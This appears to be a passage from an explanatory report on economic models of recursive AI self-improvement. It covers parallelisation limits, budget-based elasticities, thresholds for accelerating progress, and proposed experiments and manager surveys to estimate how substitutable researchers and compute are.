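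The long-run outcome depends on how fast parallelisation technology improves. If it keeps up with research inputs, progress explodes, as the standard models predict. If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, progress still explodes, but later. If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

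Whether progress accelerates can depend on how fast the limit on useful parallel work rises. In a simple model, AI labour grows in proportion to A, and the amount of it that can usefully work in parallel grows as A^π. Once that limit binds, progress accelerates if φ + πλ > 1. The table uses φ = 0.7 and λ = 0.8.

| π | Time for each doubling of A, relative to the previous one | Result |
|---|---|---|
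| 1 or more | 0.71 | acceleration as in the standard model |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | slower acceleration |
| 0.375 | 1.00 | steady exponential growth |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | growth slows |

Nobody has measured π. Trammell thinks that technology has usually been held back more by a shortage of researchers than by a shortage of ways to coordinate them, but this record comes from a time when research staffs grew slowly. The limit also applies only to adding researchers. Better judgement about experiments, which *TasteVal* measures, could speed up research without a larger team. More varied ways of thinking could too. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

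Trammell proposes giving increasingly large teams of AI agents a fixed amount of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient to train. The current limit would be the team size at which extra agents mostly duplicate one another's work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly investment raises that limit. Every team needs the same amount of time and the same starting point because agents that work for longer also run out of easy improvements, which can look like a failure to work in parallel.

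METR's tests of agents on NanoGPT don't separate these effects. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that METR compared what people and agents achieve as spending rises. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in training speed. An agent's first gains cost less, but its progress roughly levelled off after it had spent a few thousand dollars. This curve comes from a single run, in which extra inference soon stopped helping the agent. It doesn't show whether a well-coordinated team would have gone further.

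### Reading elasticities from a company's budget

Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, among them Trammell, avoid choosing a production function in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask only for local elasticities, meaning the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent from its present level. Progress in capabilities is accelerating on its own if

return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

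The return to research is the same ratio of growth rates that Tadepalli uses for efficiency. The other factors are how much a more capable model adds to research effort and how much better algorithms increase a model's capability.

If a company minimises its costs, some of these elasticities can be calculated from its budget. The last dollar spent on staff, experimental compute or AI researchers must then add equally to research effort, or the company would move money between them. Suppose AI researchers take 20 per cent of the budget. Adding 1 per cent more of them costs 0.2 per cent of the budget, so it raises research effort by 0.2 per cent. This holds for any smooth production function with constant returns to scale, whatever the value of σ. If a company doesn't minimise costs, its spending still reflects its beliefs about what each input contributes.

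By the same reasoning, total research effort grows at the average of its inputs' growth rates, weighted by each input's share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff and experimental compute grow about threefold a year. They leave out the compute used to run AI researchers because nobody outside the companies knows its share of spending. They assume that algorithmic efficiency also grows threefold a year, so the return to research is about one.

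The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability by combining many benchmarks into one score. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises the score by about 0.065 points. Progress keeps accelerating only if those 0.065 points raise research effort by at least 1 per cent, or about 15 per cent for each full point.

The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. If the earlier model had not made them any more productive, each point added about 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and because research also needs compute, total research effort rises by less than engineers' productivity. They conclude that progress is not yet self-sustaining, though each point has been having a larger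 effect.

The threshold is no more certain than the estimate behind it. Epoch AI's 2026 review put software progress at about tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the other figures unchanged, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold about 7 per cent, which is below 9. But OpenAI's compute for internal coding models grew enormously in 2026. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year while efficiency grows as before, the return to research is lower and the threshold higher.

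The 9 per cent gain can be checked against the budget. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, from the trade-off between training and inference compute, that one more point of capability is worth about 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. Multiplying this by AI researchers' share of the budget gives the gain in research effort. A gain of 9 per cent would require a share of about 30 to 60 per cent, and reaching the 15 per cent threshold would require at least half, but they assume the share is still low. Either the engineers' estimate is too high, or a better model is worth more than estimated from the older data on inference, or companies spend too little on AI researchers.

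### What could weaken the feedback

An acceleration in research may not last, because local elasticities describe only current conditions. When inputs are complements, an input's elasticity falls as it becomes more abundant relative to the others. In the example above, if AI labour grew tenfold while everything else stayed fixed, its share of the credit for research would fall from 20 per cent to about 5 per cent at σ = 0.61, but would stay at 20 per cent at σ = 1. A shortage of human judgement, experimental compute or inference compute could weaken the acceleration in this way, and a shortage of data or training compute could limit how much better algorithms raise capability.

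Cunningham and colleagues also expect "growth spurts", because AI will improve some algorithms faster than others. Suppose that training needs two processes, each using half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process came to need no compute at all, overall efficiency would only double. Because total compute is the sum of what the two processes use, overall efficiency is a CES function of their efficiencies with σ = 0.5. Some algorithms also have little room left to improve. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can improve at most twofold.

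AI may also become good at research whose results a program can score, but improve little at finding major new methods or at most other work. Algorithms could then improve rapidly while the wider economy changed slowly.

Other changes could strengthen the feedback. AI may learn tasks that now need people, and higher revenue can pay for more chips and data. The growing use of compute for AI researchers could reflect a high σ, since an abundant input takes a larger share of spending when it is a substitute. In Tadepalli's model, the share can also grow with σ below one, because AI learns more tasks. Spending shares can therefore give today's elasticities without revealing σ.

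### Experiments and a survey inside companies

Ho and Whitfill proposed random compute budgets, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest also giving research teams random amounts of labour. This would be expensive. Using AI researchers instead of people would cost less, but the result might not apply to human teams.

The cheapest proposal is to survey managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers and the same compute, with twice the compute and the same researchers, and with twice as much of both. Comparing their answers gives a simple test of σ. The table assumes that labour and compute matter equally and that research effort has constant returns to scale.

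| σ | Progress with twice the researchers | With twice the compute | The two gains multiplied | With twice both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.78 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 2.12 | 2 |

If doubling both inputs brings more than the two separate gains multiplied together, the inputs are complements. This test works even if one input matters more than the other or duplicated work reduces all the gains. But the gains from a doubling would be similar whether or not the inputs are complements, as they would be in a company's own records. Asking managers about ten times as much of each input would make the difference clearer, but no manager has seen that situation.

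### Where the three models disagree

Tadepalli's baseline and the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues both put the basic return to research at about one, but only Tadepalli's baseline meets the conditions for acceleration. Most of the difference comes from timing. In Tadepalli's long run, AI does almost all the research, so gains in efficiency pass fully into research effort. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the return by AI's present contribution, and their figures give about 0.56. Progress could therefore fail to meet the conditions now but meet them once AI does more of the research.

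Tadepalli's efficiency condition depends on AI researchers becoming cheaper to run, a gain that Cunningham and colleagues leave out of their main calculation. They treat it in an appendix as a second feedback loop, which could make progress accelerate even if the main loop is too weak to do so. They regard METR's NanoGPT result as a sign that the second loop is currently weak.

Trammell's argument challenges Tadepalli's model more directly. Tadepalli assumes that an AI twice as efficient at a task does twice the useful work on it, however much AI labour the task already has. That assumption fails if only a limited amount of work on the task can be done in parallel, and both conditions can then hold without producing an acceleration. The local method can account for such a limit, because the response to extra AI labour would fall, but a company might not discover the limit until it reaches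 it.

If all these inputs are complements, their limits combine. Let s again be the rate at which reliable experiments must grow with the largest models, so that fixed chips allow a number of experiments that grows as A^(1 − s). Long-run acceleration then requires

φ + λ × (the smallest of η, μ/(1 − σ), π and 1 − s) > 1

With φ = 0.7 and λ = 0.8, the smallest term must exceed 0.375. At the rough estimate of s = 0.6, the term for experiments is barely above this threshold, and any of the other three could still be below it. Rapidly making AI researchers cheaper to run would not help if experiments or coordination kept falling behind.

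If a company doubled the number of AI agents doing its research and progress did not speed up, it could not tell from that result alone which limit it had reached. It would have to relax each limit separately, by giving the same agents more help from human researchers, more chips for experiments or better tools for dividing the work, and compare how much each change helped.
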